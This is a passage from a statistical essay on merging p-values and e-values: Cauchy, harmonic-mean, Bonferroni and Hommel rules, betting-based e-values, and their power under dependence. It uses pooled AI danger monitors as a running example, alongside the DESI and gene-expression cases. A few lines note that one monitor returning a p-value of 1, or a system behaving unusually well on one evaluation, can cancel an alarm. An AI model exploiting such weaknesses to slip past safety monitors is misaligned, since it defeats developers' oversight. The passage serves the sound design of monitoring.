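The Cauchy score is symmetric, so a p-value of 0.01 scores 31.8 and one of 0.99 scores −31.8. As a p-value approaches 1, its score falls towards minus infinity and can cancel all the other evidence, a weakness the Cauchy rule shares with Stouffer's.

If the fifth p-value in the running example is 0.99 instead of 0.05, the Cauchy rule's result rises from 0.022 to 0.046. If that p-value is 0.999, the result is 0.99, and if it is exactly 1, the result is 1. The harmonic mean stays at 0.024 throughout.

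Fang and colleagues note that p-values near 1 are common with discrete data, with large numbers of tests, and when the model behind a p-value is wrong. Conformal p-values are discrete, and with 99 reference cases, a monitor that detects nothing returns exactly 1 on one system in 100. If one of five monitors detects a danger and the other four are independent and detect nothing, there is a 4% chance that at least one of the four returns 1 and cancels the alarm. A system that behaves unusually well on one evaluation would cancel it more reliably, which is a bad property in a safety test.

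To fix this, they replace every p-value above 0.99 with 0.99, so that no score can be lower than −31.8. The average is no longer exactly Cauchy, but for K independent tests they prove that its tail probability lies between the Cauchy value and that value times 1.01^K. For five tests, the upper bound is only 5% above the Cauchy value. With many tests, the bound is too loose to be useful, so they use a limiting distribution or simulation instead.

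A stronger version keeps only the right half of the Cauchy distribution. The *half-Cauchy* score is cot(πp/2), which is never negative and is zero when p is 1. The next table shows the combined p-values in the example. The values for the half-Cauchy and harmonic rules are uncorrected.

| Rule | Fifth signal at 0.05 | Fifth signal at 0.99 | Fifth signal at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.022 | 0.046 | 1 |
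| Truncated Cauchy | 0.022–0.023 | 0.046–0.048 | 0.046–0.048 |
| Half-Cauchy | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Removing the negative scores also removes the exact cancellation that made the average of independent Cauchy scores also Cauchy. Like the harmonic mean, the half-Cauchy rule therefore needs a small correction at ordinary significance levels, which several authors have provided. Gui, Mao and colleagues favour scores with a lower limit partly because their results on validity and power require one. Those results therefore cover the harmonic mean and truncated Cauchy rules but not the original Cauchy rule.

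For five conformal danger signals, the original Cauchy rule is hard to recommend because a single p-value of 1 can keep it from rejecting. The harmonic mean with Wilson's stricter threshold avoids that problem and is just as simple. At the 5% level the threshold is about 0.04, and the example's harmonic mean of 0.022 is well below it. The developer would then report a danger that Hommel's rule and all three scaled means miss at the same level. This assumes that the dependence among the monitors doesn't push the rule's false positive rate above 5%.

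## Average e-values instead

Every rule so far starts from p-values and either assumes something about their dependence or gives up statistical power to guard against it. Statisticians including Vladimir Vovk, Ruodu Wang, Glenn Shafer, Peter Grünwald and Aaditya Ramdas propose using e-values instead. If each monitor reports an e-value, the plain average is also an e-value under any dependence, with no multiplier. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, call this merging problem "more or less trivial". *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that independence is the easy case for combining p-values and arbitrary dependence the hard one, whereas arbitrary dependence is the easy case for e-values.

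### Betting against the null

The standard way to design an e-value, the payout of a one-dollar bet against the null, is to name an alternative and use the likelihood ratio. Write f for the density of the data under the null and g for the density under the alternative. The expected value of g/f under the null is exactly 1, because

∫ (g(x)/f(x)) f(x) dx = ∫ g(x) dx = 1.

Suppose a monitor's score z is standard normal on safe systems, and the developer expects dangerous systems to score 2 standard deviations higher. A one-dollar bet against safety then returns the likelihood ratio, e^(2z−2), in dollars. A score of 0 returns 14 cents, a score of 1, halfway between the two means, returns one dollar, and a score of 2.33, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01, returns about 14 dollars.

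Markov's inequality again sets the rejection threshold at 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. E-values below the threshold can still be evidence against the null. Vovk and Wang quote a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, under which an e-value between about 3.2 and 10 is substantial evidence and one between 10 and 32 is strong.

A low e-value is generally not evidence of safety. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the extreme case of a bet that always returns one dollar. This is a valid e-value, but it stays at 1 however dangerous the system is. A low likelihood ratio does favour the null, but only over the alternative in its numerator.

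### Averages need no assumption, products do

The proof for averages takes one line. If the weights w₁, …, w_K are non-negative, add up to 1 and do not depend on the data, then under the null

E[w₁E₁ + … + w_K E_K] = w₁E[E₁] + … + w_K E[E_K] ≤ w₁ + … + w_K = 1.

The first step holds under any dependence. In betting terms, the developer splits one dollar among five bets. None of the bets has a positive expected profit, so the portfolio doesn't either.

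The weights must not depend on the data. Suppose five monitors each output 5 on a different fifth of safe systems and 0 on the rest. Each output is a valid e-value because it averages 1 over safe systems, but a developer who always gives all the weight to the largest output reports 5 on every safe system.

Multiplying e-values corresponds to betting in succession and staking all the winnings each time. The product of two e-values has an expected value of at most 1 if they are independent. A weaker condition is enough, namely that the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 *given* the first, since then

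E[E₁E₂] = E[E₁ × E(E₂ | E₁)] ≤ E[E₁] ≤ 1.

Vovk and Wang call e-values that meet this condition *sequential*. They describe a series of laboratories, each of which makes sure its e-value is valid given the earlier laboratories' results.

In the running example, the five likelihood ratios are 14.2, 8.2, 5.8, 4.5 and 3.6. The next table shows three ways to combine them and includes the variant in which the fifth p-value is 0.99.

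| Combination | Valid under | Original five signals | Fifth signal at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | every dependence | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Average of the products of all pairs | independence or sequential validity | 49 | 37 |
| Product | independence or sequential validity | 11,000 | 3.9 |

The average of 7.3 is substantial evidence on Jeffreys's scale but well below the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level, so the developer does not reject. The product of 11,000 is close in strength to the p-value of one in 14,000 from Fisher's rule, and it also assumes independence. One monitor with a low likelihood ratio removes most of the product but barely changes the average. If that monitor returned a conformal p-value of exactly 1, its likelihood ratio would be 0 and so would the product.

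Vovk and Wang prove that no rule valid for independent e-values gives a larger value than the product when all the inputs are at least 1. When some inputs are below 1, no single rule is best. Averaging the products of all pairs is one of many admissible compromises.

When e-values are dependent, their product can have an expected value on safe systems far above 1, the limit for a valid e-value. If the five scores are jointly normal and each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the product's expected value is 55. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 485 million. Most of that expected value comes from extremely rare, very large products, so the false alarm rate rises less than the expected value does. At a correlation of 0.5, the product reaches 100 on 3.0% of safe systems instead of the permitted 1%, and 1,000 on 1.5% of them instead of 0.1%.

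Averaging protects only against dependence. If every monitor's score on safe systems drifts up by half a standard deviation, the expected value of each e-value rises from 1 to 2.7, and so does the expected value of their average. At a threshold of 20, the guaranteed upper bound on the false alarm rate then rises from 5% to 13.6%.

### No other rule does better

Vovk and Wang prove that no symmetric rule improves on the average. Their argument resembles the one that limited symmetric p-value rules to Simes's value. Suppose that on 13.8% of safe systems the five monitors return 14.2, 8.2, 5.8, 4.5 and 3.6 in random order, and that on all the others they return 0. The average of the five numbers is 7.3, so each monitor's expected value is 0.138 × 7.3 = 1 and every e-value is valid. A symmetric rule that turned these five numbers into anything above 7.3 would have an expected value above 1, so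 its output would not be an e-value.

The same construction works for any five numbers whose average is above 1, so whenever a symmetric rule's output exceeds 1, it is no larger than the average. For instance, the e-value counterpart of Bonferroni's correction divides the largest e-value by the number of monitors, which gives 14.2/5 = 2.8 in the example. The result cannot exceed the average because the other e-values are not negative. For p-values, by contrast, Bonferroni's correction is admissible.

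Wang (2024) showed in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values* that, without the symmetry condition, every admissible rule is a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1. Putting weight on the constant means leaving part of the dollar unbet. Statisticians had expected this result, but Wang's proof needed a minimax theorem and optimal transport theory.

Clerico (2025) gives a much shorter proof in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*. If a collection of points averages to (1, …, 1) under some set of probabilities, a random draw from them produces K valid e-values, so the rule's outputs at those points must average to at most 1 under the same probabilities. The lowest concave surface above the rule is therefore no higher than 1 at (1, …, 1), and some flat plane that passes through height 1 at that point lies above the whole surface.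 Such a plane is a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1. The proof also covers rules whose output can fall when an input rises.

Wang's result also covers merging yes-or-no tests at a common level. A test at the 5% level can be written as an e-value that equals 20 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) notes that the average of two such tests can also fall halfway between these values, which an ordinary test cannot express. If one of two monitors rejects, the average is 10, and a developer who works with e-values can keep that 10 for later use as partial evidence.

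### The alternative behind the average

A single monitor's likelihood ratio is the best bet against a particular alternative. The average of five likelihood ratios is also a likelihood ratio, so it too is the best bet against some alternative, which is worth identifying.

Write f(x) for the joint density of all K scores on safe systems, f_k for the density of score k alone, and g for the density of a score that the danger has shifted. The joint density factors as f(x) = f_k(x_k) × f(others | x_k). Dividing by f_k(x_k) and averaging over the monitors gives

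(1/K) Σ g(x_k)/f_k(x_k) = [(1/K) Σ g(x_k) × f(others | x_k)] / f(x).

The expression in square brackets is a joint density. We can sample from it by picking one monitor at random, drawing its score from the shifted distribution, and then drawing the other scores from their distribution on a safe system, conditional on that monitor's score. For every f, the average is the joint likelihood ratio against this alternative, and we can compute it without knowing f. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate has more power against this alternative than one that thresholds the average.

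The alternative depends on how the monitors' scores are related on safe systems. If the scores are independent, one shifts by 2 standard deviations and the other four don't move. If they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the other four shift by 1 standard deviation on average, because a safe system with one high score tends to have other high ones. If the monitors are copies of one another, all five scores shift by 2 standard deviations. Averaging is therefore well suited to sparse signals from independent monitors and to dense signals from nearly identical ones.

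It is badly suited to dense signals from independent monitors, where each response is fresh evidence. Suppose that the danger shifts all five scores by 2 and the developer knows the correlation between them. The correct joint likelihood ratio for the example is then:

| Correlation between each pair | Joint likelihood ratio if all five scores shift by 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 7.3 |
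| 0.2 | 177 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging loses almost nothing. At 0.5, it prevents the developer from rejecting at the 5% level, because 22 passes the threshold of 20 and 7.3 does not. At 0, it discards nearly all the evidence. Averaging gives 7.3 in every row because it doesn't use the correlation, so the developer doesn't need to know the correlation but can't gain power when it is low.

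### From p-values to e-values and back

Many monitors report only p-values, which a calibrator can turn into e-values. Vovk and Wang show that a non-negative decreasing function is a calibrator if and only if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. The area is exactly 1 for the functions κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2 the calibrator is 1/(2√p), which turns the five p-values into 5.0, 3.5, 2.9, 2.5 and 2.2, for an average of only 3.2.

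The likelihood ratio e^(2z−2) is also a calibrator, because z is a function of the p-value and the area under the curve is 1. The gap between 7.3 and 3.2 therefore comes from how each calibrator distributes its area, not from starting with p-values. Half of the area under 1/(2√p) lies over p-values above 0.25, which are no evidence against the null. The likelihood ratio, which is designed for a shift of 2, has only 9% of its area there.

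No calibrator can turn a p-value p into an e-value larger than 1/p. A calibrator that reaches this limit at one p-value must assign the same e-value to every smaller p-value and 0 to every larger one. More gradual calibrators give e-values below 1/p. Even if the developer could choose the best κ after seeing the p-value, which is not allowed, a p-value of 0.05 would give an e-value of at most 2.5, and a p-value of 0.01 would give at most 8.0.

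Converting an e-value back to a p-value also loses evidence. The reciprocal 1/e is a valid p-value, and Vovk and Wang prove that no valid conversion gives a smaller one. Converting a single p-value to the e-value 1/(2√p) and back gives 2√p, so 0.01 becomes 0.2. Converting the five p-values in the example to e-values, averaging them and converting the result back gives 0.31. Doubling the average of the original p-values gives 0.06, which is also valid under any dependence.

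Vovk and colleagues call converting p-values to e-values and then averaging them "a poor procedure". Their own admissible rules also average e-values, but they use a separate calibrator for each significance level, whereas this procedure uses one calibrator for all levels. In a test at the 5% level, any amount by which the e-values sum to more than 20 per monitor is wasted, and so is any e-value assigned to p-values too large to matter. A developer who converts one p-value with 1/(2√p) rejects at the 5% level only if p is at most 0.000625, so the false alarm rate is 80 times lower than it needs to be.

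A developer who has only p-values and wants only a decision at one fixed level should therefore combine the p-values directly. Chugg and colleagues similarly advise that good e-values usually have to be designed as e-values from the start.

The design matters especially with conformal p-values. With 99 reference cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so e^(2z−2) is at most 14.2 on any monitor. The average therefore cannot reach the 20 needed to reject, even if all five monitors rank the new system above every reference case. Rejection becomes possible with about 160 reference cases using e^(2z−2), and with 1,599 using 1/(2√p).

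A more direct construction avoids this ceiling. If the danger scores are positive, the developer can divide the new system's score by the average score of all 100 cases, including the new one. When the cases are exchangeable, this ratio has the same expected value for each case. The 100 ratios always average to 1, so that expected value is 1 and the new system's ratio is an e-value. It can come close to 100 if the new system's score is far larger than all the others combined. Ramdas and Wang call this type of e-value a *soft-rank e-value*.

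### Watching the evidence as it arrives

Researchers rarely decide in advance how much data they will collect. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial on 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more patients. Fisher's rule cannot validly combine the two batches, because its guarantee assumes that the second batch would have existed whatever the first one showed. Recomputing one p-value from all 80 patients fails for the same reason. Even if the boss cancels the extension, the original p-value is not strictly valid, because with different data the trial would have continued.

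An *e-process* removes this difficulty. It is a sequence of e-values, one for each moment at which the researcher might stop, and the e-value at the stopping time has expectation at most 1 under every stopping rule that uses only the data so far. A running product of sequential e-values is an e-process, but an arbitrary sequence of e-values need not be, since a researcher could wait for an unusually large one and stop there.

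*Ville's inequality* extends Markov's inequality to the whole path of an e-process. Under the null, the probability that the process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, suppose the researcher stops as soon as the process reaches 20, and let q be the probability that this happens. The expected value at the stopping time is at least 20q and at most 1, so q is at most 1/20. The guarantee still holds if the researcher checks the e-process after every patient, extends the trial or abandons it.

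For pooled monitors, this suggests multiplying over time and averaging across monitors. Suppose each of five monitors scores successive batches of fresh transcripts, and the developer multiplies each monitor's likelihood ratios over the batches and then averages the five products. If only one monitor responds to the danger, and its scores shift by 2 standard deviations, its e-value typically grows by a factor of e² = 7.4 per batch, reaching 55 after two batches and 403 after three. The other four monitors can't pull the average below one fifth of that, so the average is at least 11 after two batches and 81 after three. The loss from averaging stays within this factor of five however long the monitoring goes on, and here it delays the alarm by about one batch.

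If the developer decides when to stop this scheme by looking at all five monitors, each new e-value must be valid given everything that all five have returned so far. Independence between one monitor's batches does not guarantee this. Reusing a fixed set of reference cases would violate the condition, because a set that happens to score low would make batch after batch look alarming. A stylistic habit throughout a harmless model's transcripts would violate it in the same way.

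### Dark energy and overlapping data

Cosmologists have met the problem of dependent evidence in data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe has expanded at different times. The standard cosmological model treats dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, as constant. DESI's second data release, combined with other observations, favoured changing dark energy over constant dark energy by about 3 to 4 standard deviations. That release includes the observations from the first, reprocessed together with newer data, so the two results are not independent. Only the DESI collaboration can estimate how strongly they depend on each other, and it has not published the figures.

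Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas (2026), in *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, computed an e-value from each release. They averaged the likelihood ratio over a grid of alternatives in which dark energy varies, which already uses the averaging rule. The first release gave 1.05 and the second 33.97. Their product, 35.7, would pass the threshold of 20, but it counts the shared observations twice. Their average is 17.51, which is below the threshold.

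The combined e-value depended on how the overlap was modelled. Kim and colleagues tried a model in which the second release inherits the same fraction of the first one's noise at every distance, and the combined e-value was at least 64.7. When they let the fraction vary with distance, the lower bound fell to 16.2. If the dependence only has to be jointly normal and fit the published error estimates, the combined e-value could be anything from near zero to arbitrarily large.

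The average needs no such model, but its result here depends on the weights. With a quarter of the weight on the first release and three quarters on the second, the average would be 25.7, enough to reject. Kim and colleagues concede that they chose equal weights after the second release was public. For the third release, they have fixed weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 in advance, in proportion to observing time. The weighted sum so far is 11.4, so the third release needs an e-value of about 15 for the sum to reach 20. The sum can only grow as releases arrive, and its final value has an expectation of at most 1, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a false rejection across all looks, under any dependence between the releases.

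This protection reduces power, as the same data show. For the second release alone, Markov's inequality bounds the p-value at 0.0295. When Kim and colleagues simulated the null, they found that an e-value that high occurs with probability 0.000225, about 130 times smaller than the bound. Bonferroni's correction for two releases doubles that probability to 0.00045. The correction is also valid under any dependence, and it rejects easily at the 5% level where the average does not, so it was the better tool for a single decision at that level. Kim and colleagues prefer the e-value because it measures evidence against a stated alternative and remains valid at later releases under a rule fixed in advance.

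Their sensitivity checks give reason for caution about the inputs. A narrower range of alternatives raises the second release's e-value to 144, and two wider ranges lower it to 10.7 and 4.8. Dropping one of the seven distance bins lowers it to 0.49. A systematic offset of about 1% of the measurement error, always in the same direction, would be enough to lower the guaranteed value to 20. Averaging doesn't fix any of these problems, because none of them concerns dependence.

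### Low power and the choice of bet

The DESI figures illustrate the most common objection to e-values, which is low power at a fixed level, even with one monitor. If a dangerous system scores 2 standard deviations higher than a safe one, an ordinary test at the 5% level catches 64% of dangerous systems. A test that flags a system only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 catches 31%, with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The two tests use the same score and differ only in the cutoff, which is stricter in the second.

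With a single monitor, lowering the threshold to 3.6 reproduces the ordinary test, because the likelihood ratio exceeds 3.6 on exactly 5% of safe systems. With an average of five, the exact threshold depends on the unknown dependence, but the threshold can still be lowered to 12.8. On the 5% of safe systems where a monitor's likelihood ratio is highest, its mean is 12.8, so the average of the five cannot exceed 12.8 on more than 5% of safe systems, whatever the dependence. By the same reasoning, the 7.3 in the running example corresponds to a p-value of 0.107 instead of 1/7.3 = 0.138. That is still too large to reject at the 5% level, and the lower threshold no longer allows the developer to stop or continue at will.

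Defenders of e-values reply that methods should not be judged at a fixed level, because researchers seldom stick to one. An analyst who plans to test at 5% but reports a striking result as significant at 1% has violated the condition that makes the p-value valid, which is that the level is fixed in advance. The strictest level at which a p-value rejects is the p-value itself. If an analyst always reports that level, the expected value of one over the reported level is infinite under the null. If the analyst reports 1/e instead, that expectation is the expected value of e, which is at most 1.

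*Axioms for validity* (Koning, 2026) derives the limit on this expectation from three conditions. Validity must depend only on how often each decision occurs, and it must agree with the classical definition when the level is fixed. Choosing between valid procedures independently of the data must also give a valid procedure, and choosing between invalid ones must give an invalid one. P-values violate the last condition. Take one supposed p-value that is uniform over the values below 0.01 and above 0.51, and another that is uniform between 0.01 and 0.51. Neither is valid, because the first is below 0.01 twice as often as it should be and the second is below 0.05 on 8% of safe systems. But a developer who tosses a coin to decide which one to report gets a valid p-value. This can't happen with e-values, because an average of expected values above 1 is also above 1.

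Koning's example makes the disagreement precise but does not resolve it. Someone who cares only about the long-run frequency of false alarms at one level has no reason to object to the coin toss, but someone who will see which of the two p-values it selected has good reason to.

Another objection is that the e-value depends on the alternative the analyst chooses. In the running example, the average e-value is 4.3 if the developer bets on a shift of 1 standard deviation, 7.3 for a shift of 2, 4.8 for a shift of 3 and only 1.2 for a shift of 4. The developer cannot pick the shift with the highest e-value after seeing the data. Kim and colleagues show for their own models that the maximised likelihood ratio has an infinite expected value under the null. The developer can instead average over the four shifts and get 4.4, which is valid and protects against a very bad guess, but is lower than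 the best single bet.

Chugg and colleagues accept that e-values are not unique, but answer that most problems also admit several p-values and that Bayes factors depend on a choice of prior. A poorly chosen alternative hypothesis reduces a test's power but never makes it invalid. The analyst doesn't have to believe the alternative either. One of their examples tests whether a string of bits is random by compressing it with zip, though nobody thinks zip describes how the bits arose. If the compressed string is n bits shorter, 2ⁿ is an e-value, so a saving of 5 bits gives an e-value of 32.

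They concede that the position is somewhat clearer for p-values. Statisticians who use tests broadly agree that a good p-value has high power, but those who work on e-values have not settled on a comparable standard. The usual candidate is the expected logarithm of the e-value under the alternative, which measures how fast evidence grows when the payoffs of bets are multiplied together. This standard can be generalised to several possible alternatives in more than one way, and the different versions lead to quite different e-values. For the five danger signals, the developer would have to commit to a bet before anyone has seen how a dangerous system of the new generation scores.

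## How much power the guarantee costs

A combination rule that is valid under any form of dependence can lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of its power. The loss varies with the rule, the number of signals and the actual dependence.

### The price for validity

Chen and colleagues measure the loss by comparing two thresholds for the same rule. The first keeps the false alarm rate at α under one assumed dependence, and the second keeps it there under every dependence. The *price for validity* is the first threshold divided by the second. For example, a developer using Simes's rule on five independent signals at the 1% level can reject whenever the combined value is at most 0.01. To be safe under every dependence, the threshold must drop to 0.0044, as in Hommel's rule, so the price for validity is 2.28.

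The next table gives the price at the 1% level against two benchmarks, independent tests and identical ones. Chen and colleagues calculated the figures for 50 and 400 tests, except those for the arithmetic mean. The other figures follow from the same definition.

| Rule | 5 tests: independent | 5: identical | 50: independent | 50: identical | 400: independent | 400: identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
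| Bonferroni | 1.004 | 5 | 1.005 | 50 | 1.005 | 400 |
| Simes | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Cauchy | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Geometric mean | 26 | 2.7 | 70 | 2.7 | 89 | 2.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 41 | 2 | 81 | 2 | 93 | 2 |

A rule loses little power relative to a benchmark that resembles its own worst case. Bonferroni's threshold is close to the exact threshold for independent monitors because they, like the monitors in its worst case, rarely raise false alarms together. Identical monitors always raise false alarms together, so dividing the threshold by 50 is unnecessary for them.

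The geometric and arithmetic means have the opposite pattern because they are small only when most of the p-values are small together. Identical monitors come close to the worst case for these rules, but independent monitors almost never produce 50 small p-values at once by chance. The geometric mean's guaranteed threshold for 50 tests at the 1% level is 0.0037, and the geometric mean from independent monitors on a safe system falls below it about once in 10⁶⁴ cases.

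To stay valid under any dependence, Simes's rule and the Cauchy rule must shrink their thresholds by the same factor whether the comparison is with independent tests or identical ones. Chen and colleagues prove that Simes's rule is essentially the only rule based on ordered p-values with this balance, and that the Cauchy rule is essentially the only such generalised mean. The harmonic mean nearly has it too. For 50 tests, they report factors of 6.66 against independence and 6.63 against identical tests, but the first should be the smaller, because the harmonic mean's threshold under independence is below α. Wilson's thresholds imply a factor of about 6.1 against independence.

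For these three rules, the correction factor needed to guarantee validity under any dependence grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of tests, K. For Simes, this factor is Hommel's multiplier, which increases by about 0.7 when the number of tests doubles and is only about 14 for a million tests. The Cauchy and harmonic factors approach ln K so slowly that Chen and colleagues suggest using 1.7 ln K for 100 tests or more.

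A factor of 4.5 reduces power less than its size suggests, because p-values shrink quickly as scores rise. Suppose 50 identical monitors give scores that rise by three standard deviations when a system is dangerous. A developer who knows the monitors are identical can reject at a p-value of 0.01 and catch 75% of dangerous systems. With a guarantee that holds under any dependence, the arithmetic mean catches 66%, the geometric mean 63%, Hommel's rule 56%, the scaled harmonic mean 51% and Bonferroni 29%.

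The price compares the same rule with and without the assumption of independence, so it doesn't show how one rule's power compares with another's. Bonferroni's price of 1.005 means that a developer who has already chosen Bonferroni gains almost nothing by assuming independence. But when the signals are independent and dense, Bonferroni has much less power than Fisher's rule.

### Fifty and two hundred monitors with a common factor

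To compare power, Chen and colleagues simulated one-sided tests on normal scores that share a common factor. Each score is ρ times the factor plus √(1 − ρ²) times its own noise, so any two scores have correlation ρ². They varied ρ from 0 to 1 for 50 and 200 tests, using the 1% level and 15,000 runs per setting. In one case no test had a signal. In the others, 2% of the scores shifted by four standard deviations, 10% by three, or all of them by two.

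Every rule with a guaranteed threshold kept its false alarm rate below 1%. Simes's rule also had the right rate at every ρ without Hommel's multiplier, because normal scores with non-negative correlations meet the condition under which it is valid. The harmonic and Cauchy rules could exceed 1% without their multipliers. With Fisher's threshold, the geometric mean quickly exceeded 1% as ρ rose. At ρ = 1, an exact calculation gives a rate of 26% with 50 tests and 31% with 200.

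A threshold meant for identical tests produces far too many false alarms when the tests are independent. Rejecting whenever any p-value is at or below 0.01 gives a false alarm rate of 39% with 50 independent tests and 87% with 200.

Among the guaranteed rules, Chen and colleagues found good power for Bonferroni, Hommel, the harmonic mean and the Cauchy rule. The geometric mean is not on that list, and a calculation at ρ = 0 shows why. With 50 independent tests, all shifted by two, Bonferroni catches 96% of dangerous systems, Hommel's rule about 80%, and the guaranteed geometric mean less than 0.1%, even though the geometric mean is supposed to do well with dense signals.

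When one of 50 independent tests responds, with its score shifted by four, Bonferroni detects the effect 68% of the time, Hommel 53% and the scaled harmonic mean about 50%. Bonferroni gains power with more tests if the share that respond stays the same. With 200 tests, four respond instead of one, while the score a test must reach rises only from 3.54 to 3.89, so Bonferroni's power rises to 96%.

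At ρ = 1 all 50 scores share the same noise, and the ranking of the rules changes. When every score shifts by two, the geometric mean has 25% power, Hommel 20%, the harmonic mean 17% and Bonferroni 6%. A single test at the full 1% level has 37%. Pooling the 50 copies with any guaranteed rule therefore gives less power than using just one of them, chosen in advance.

### Combined evidence from 3,170 genes

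Chen and colleagues also applied the rules to 3,170 p-values from a breast cancer study. Each p-value comes from a test of whether one gene is expressed differently in tumours with a BRCA1 mutation than in tumours with a BRCA2 mutation. They combined all the p-values, then repeatedly removed the smallest and combined the rest until the combined p-value rose above 0.05.

Every rule with a guaranteed threshold lost significance after one or two removals. The smallest p-value was 0 and the second smallest was 1.26 × 10⁻⁵, which Bonferroni multiplies by 3,169 to get 0.040. After both were removed, the remaining p-values were too large for any of these rules to reach significance. With thresholds that assume independence, Bonferroni did no better, but Simes's rule stayed significant for about 20 removals, the Cauchy rule for 70, the harmonic mean for 110 and Fisher's rule for about 400.

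Nobody knows how many of those 400 genes truly differ, so we can't conclude that the guarantee hides hundreds of real effects. The genes come from the same tumours, so their p-values are unlikely to be independent, and a modest dependence is enough to make Fisher's count unreliable. Suppose the correlation between two genes is typically 0.1 in size, positive or negative. By the covariance formula for two-sided p-values, the variance of Fisher's sum is then about 32 times what the rule assumes. A sum that appears to be 1.64 standard deviations above its mean, the usual 5% cutoff, is actually only 0.29 standard deviations above it.

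Chen and colleagues describe the removal procedure as naive, but the counts still show how much the conclusion depends on assuming independence. They do not measure lost power, which would require knowing which genes differ.

### Five signals at the 1% level

Suppose there are five danger signals, each a normal score that danger raises by two standard deviations. The next table shows the percentage of dangerous systems each rule catches at the 1% level, calculated exactly or nearly so, when the signals are independent and when they are copies of one another. One signal alone catches 37%.

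| Rule | False alarm guarantee | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer, with the correct variance | if scores are jointly normal with known correlations | 98% | 37% |
| Harmonic mean, Wilson's threshold | approximate, for most dependence | 73% | 36% |
| Simes | independence and some positive dependence | 67% | 37% |
| Bonferroni | every dependence | 65% | 19% |
| Hommel | every dependence | 52% | 27% |
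| 3.56 times the harmonic mean | every dependence | 48% | 22% |
| Average likelihood ratio, cutoff 37 | every dependence | 34% | 21% |
| Average likelihood ratio, cutoff 100 | every dependence | 11% | 10% |
| 2.70 times the geometric mean | every dependence | 11% | 25% |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | every dependence | 1% | 28% |

A short calculation gives the first and fourth rows. Under independence, Stouffer's combined score has a mean of 2√5 = 4.47 on dangerous systems and a 98% chance of exceeding its threshold of 2.33. Bonferroni requires at least one score above 2.88. Each of the five scores has a 19% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.81⁵, or 65%.

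The probability that the average likelihood ratio reaches 100 has no equally simple formula, but it has simple bounds. The five ratios must add up to at least 500. This happens whenever the largest is at least 500, which has probability 8%, and it is impossible unless the largest is at least 100, which has probability 40%. The actual probability is about 11%, so the developer does worse than with one ordinary test, even though all five signals respond.

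Much of this loss comes from the cutoff of 100, which also protects a developer who chooses the significance level after seeing the data. For a single decision at the 1% level, the argument that gave 12.8 at the 5% level shows that a cutoff of 37 is valid under any dependence. Using 37 triples the power to about 34%, still less than the power of one signal alone.

The arithmetic mean's 1% detection rate is also partly avoidable. Vovk and colleagues' improved version, which ignores how far a p-value lies above the level, detects about 10% of these systems. But an average still requires several small p-values at once, and five independent signals with a shift of two seldom produce them.

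The table also reconciles two conflicting findings about the harmonic mean. Vovk and Wang simulated rules with guaranteed thresholds and concluded that the harmonic mean almost always performed poorly, whereas Chen and colleagues found that its power was good. With its multiplier, the harmonic mean is never the best choice in the table, but it is never close to useless. Vovk and Wang used the simpler multiplier of 2 ln K, which is stricter than necessary and must have lowered its power a little further.

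### How much of that power was available?

Not knowing the dependence lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points, from 98% to 65%, only if the signals are in fact independent. If each pair instead has a correlation of 0.5 on both safe and dangerous systems, Stouffer's rule with the correct variance catches 60% of the dangerous ones, because the combined score has a mean of 10/√15 = 2.58 instead of 4.47. Bonferroni catches 47%, so the loss is 13 points.

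If a developer keeps assuming independence, Stouffer's rule raises false alarms on 9% of safe systems at this correlation instead of 1%. It also catches 89% of dangerous systems, 42 points more than Bonferroni, but most of this apparent advantage comes from the looser threshold, which the developer could have chosen openly with any rule.

Correlation has the opposite effect on sparse signals. If one of five monitor scores shifts by three standard deviations, Bonferroni catches about 55% of dangerous systems whether the scores are independent or have a correlation of 0.5. But a shift in one score alone is more surprising when the scores are correlated than when they are independent. A developer who knows the correlation can predict each score from the other four and test the prediction errors. At a correlation of 0.5, those errors have a standard deviation of 0.77, so the same shift equals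 3.9 of their standard deviations. Applying Bonferroni to the prediction errors catches 84% of dangerous systems.

None of the rules in the table can achieve this gain, because they use only the five p-values and treat every monitor alike. For sparse signals, not knowing the dependence can therefore reduce power by nearly 30 points, even though Bonferroni loses no power through its choice of threshold. The calculation assumes that the correlations and the normal distribution also hold for dangerous systems, which is harder to check than for safe ones.

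### Repeated analyses of the same data

Researchers also create dependent p-values themselves, by analysing one dataset many times. Two comparisons from 2026 concern this situation.

Cai, Guo and Hu (2026), in *MATCH*, test whether predictors help to explain data that are not single numbers, such as a county's whole distribution of household incomes. Their test splits the data at random, and different splits give different p-values, so they repeat the test and merge the results. They compared seven merging rules on simulated samples of 200, with 20 repetitions of the test. The Cauchy rule had the most power overall, followed by Bonferroni and then the harmonic mean. The median, the arithmetic and geometric means and averaged e-values had less. They also report false alarm rates close to the nominal level.

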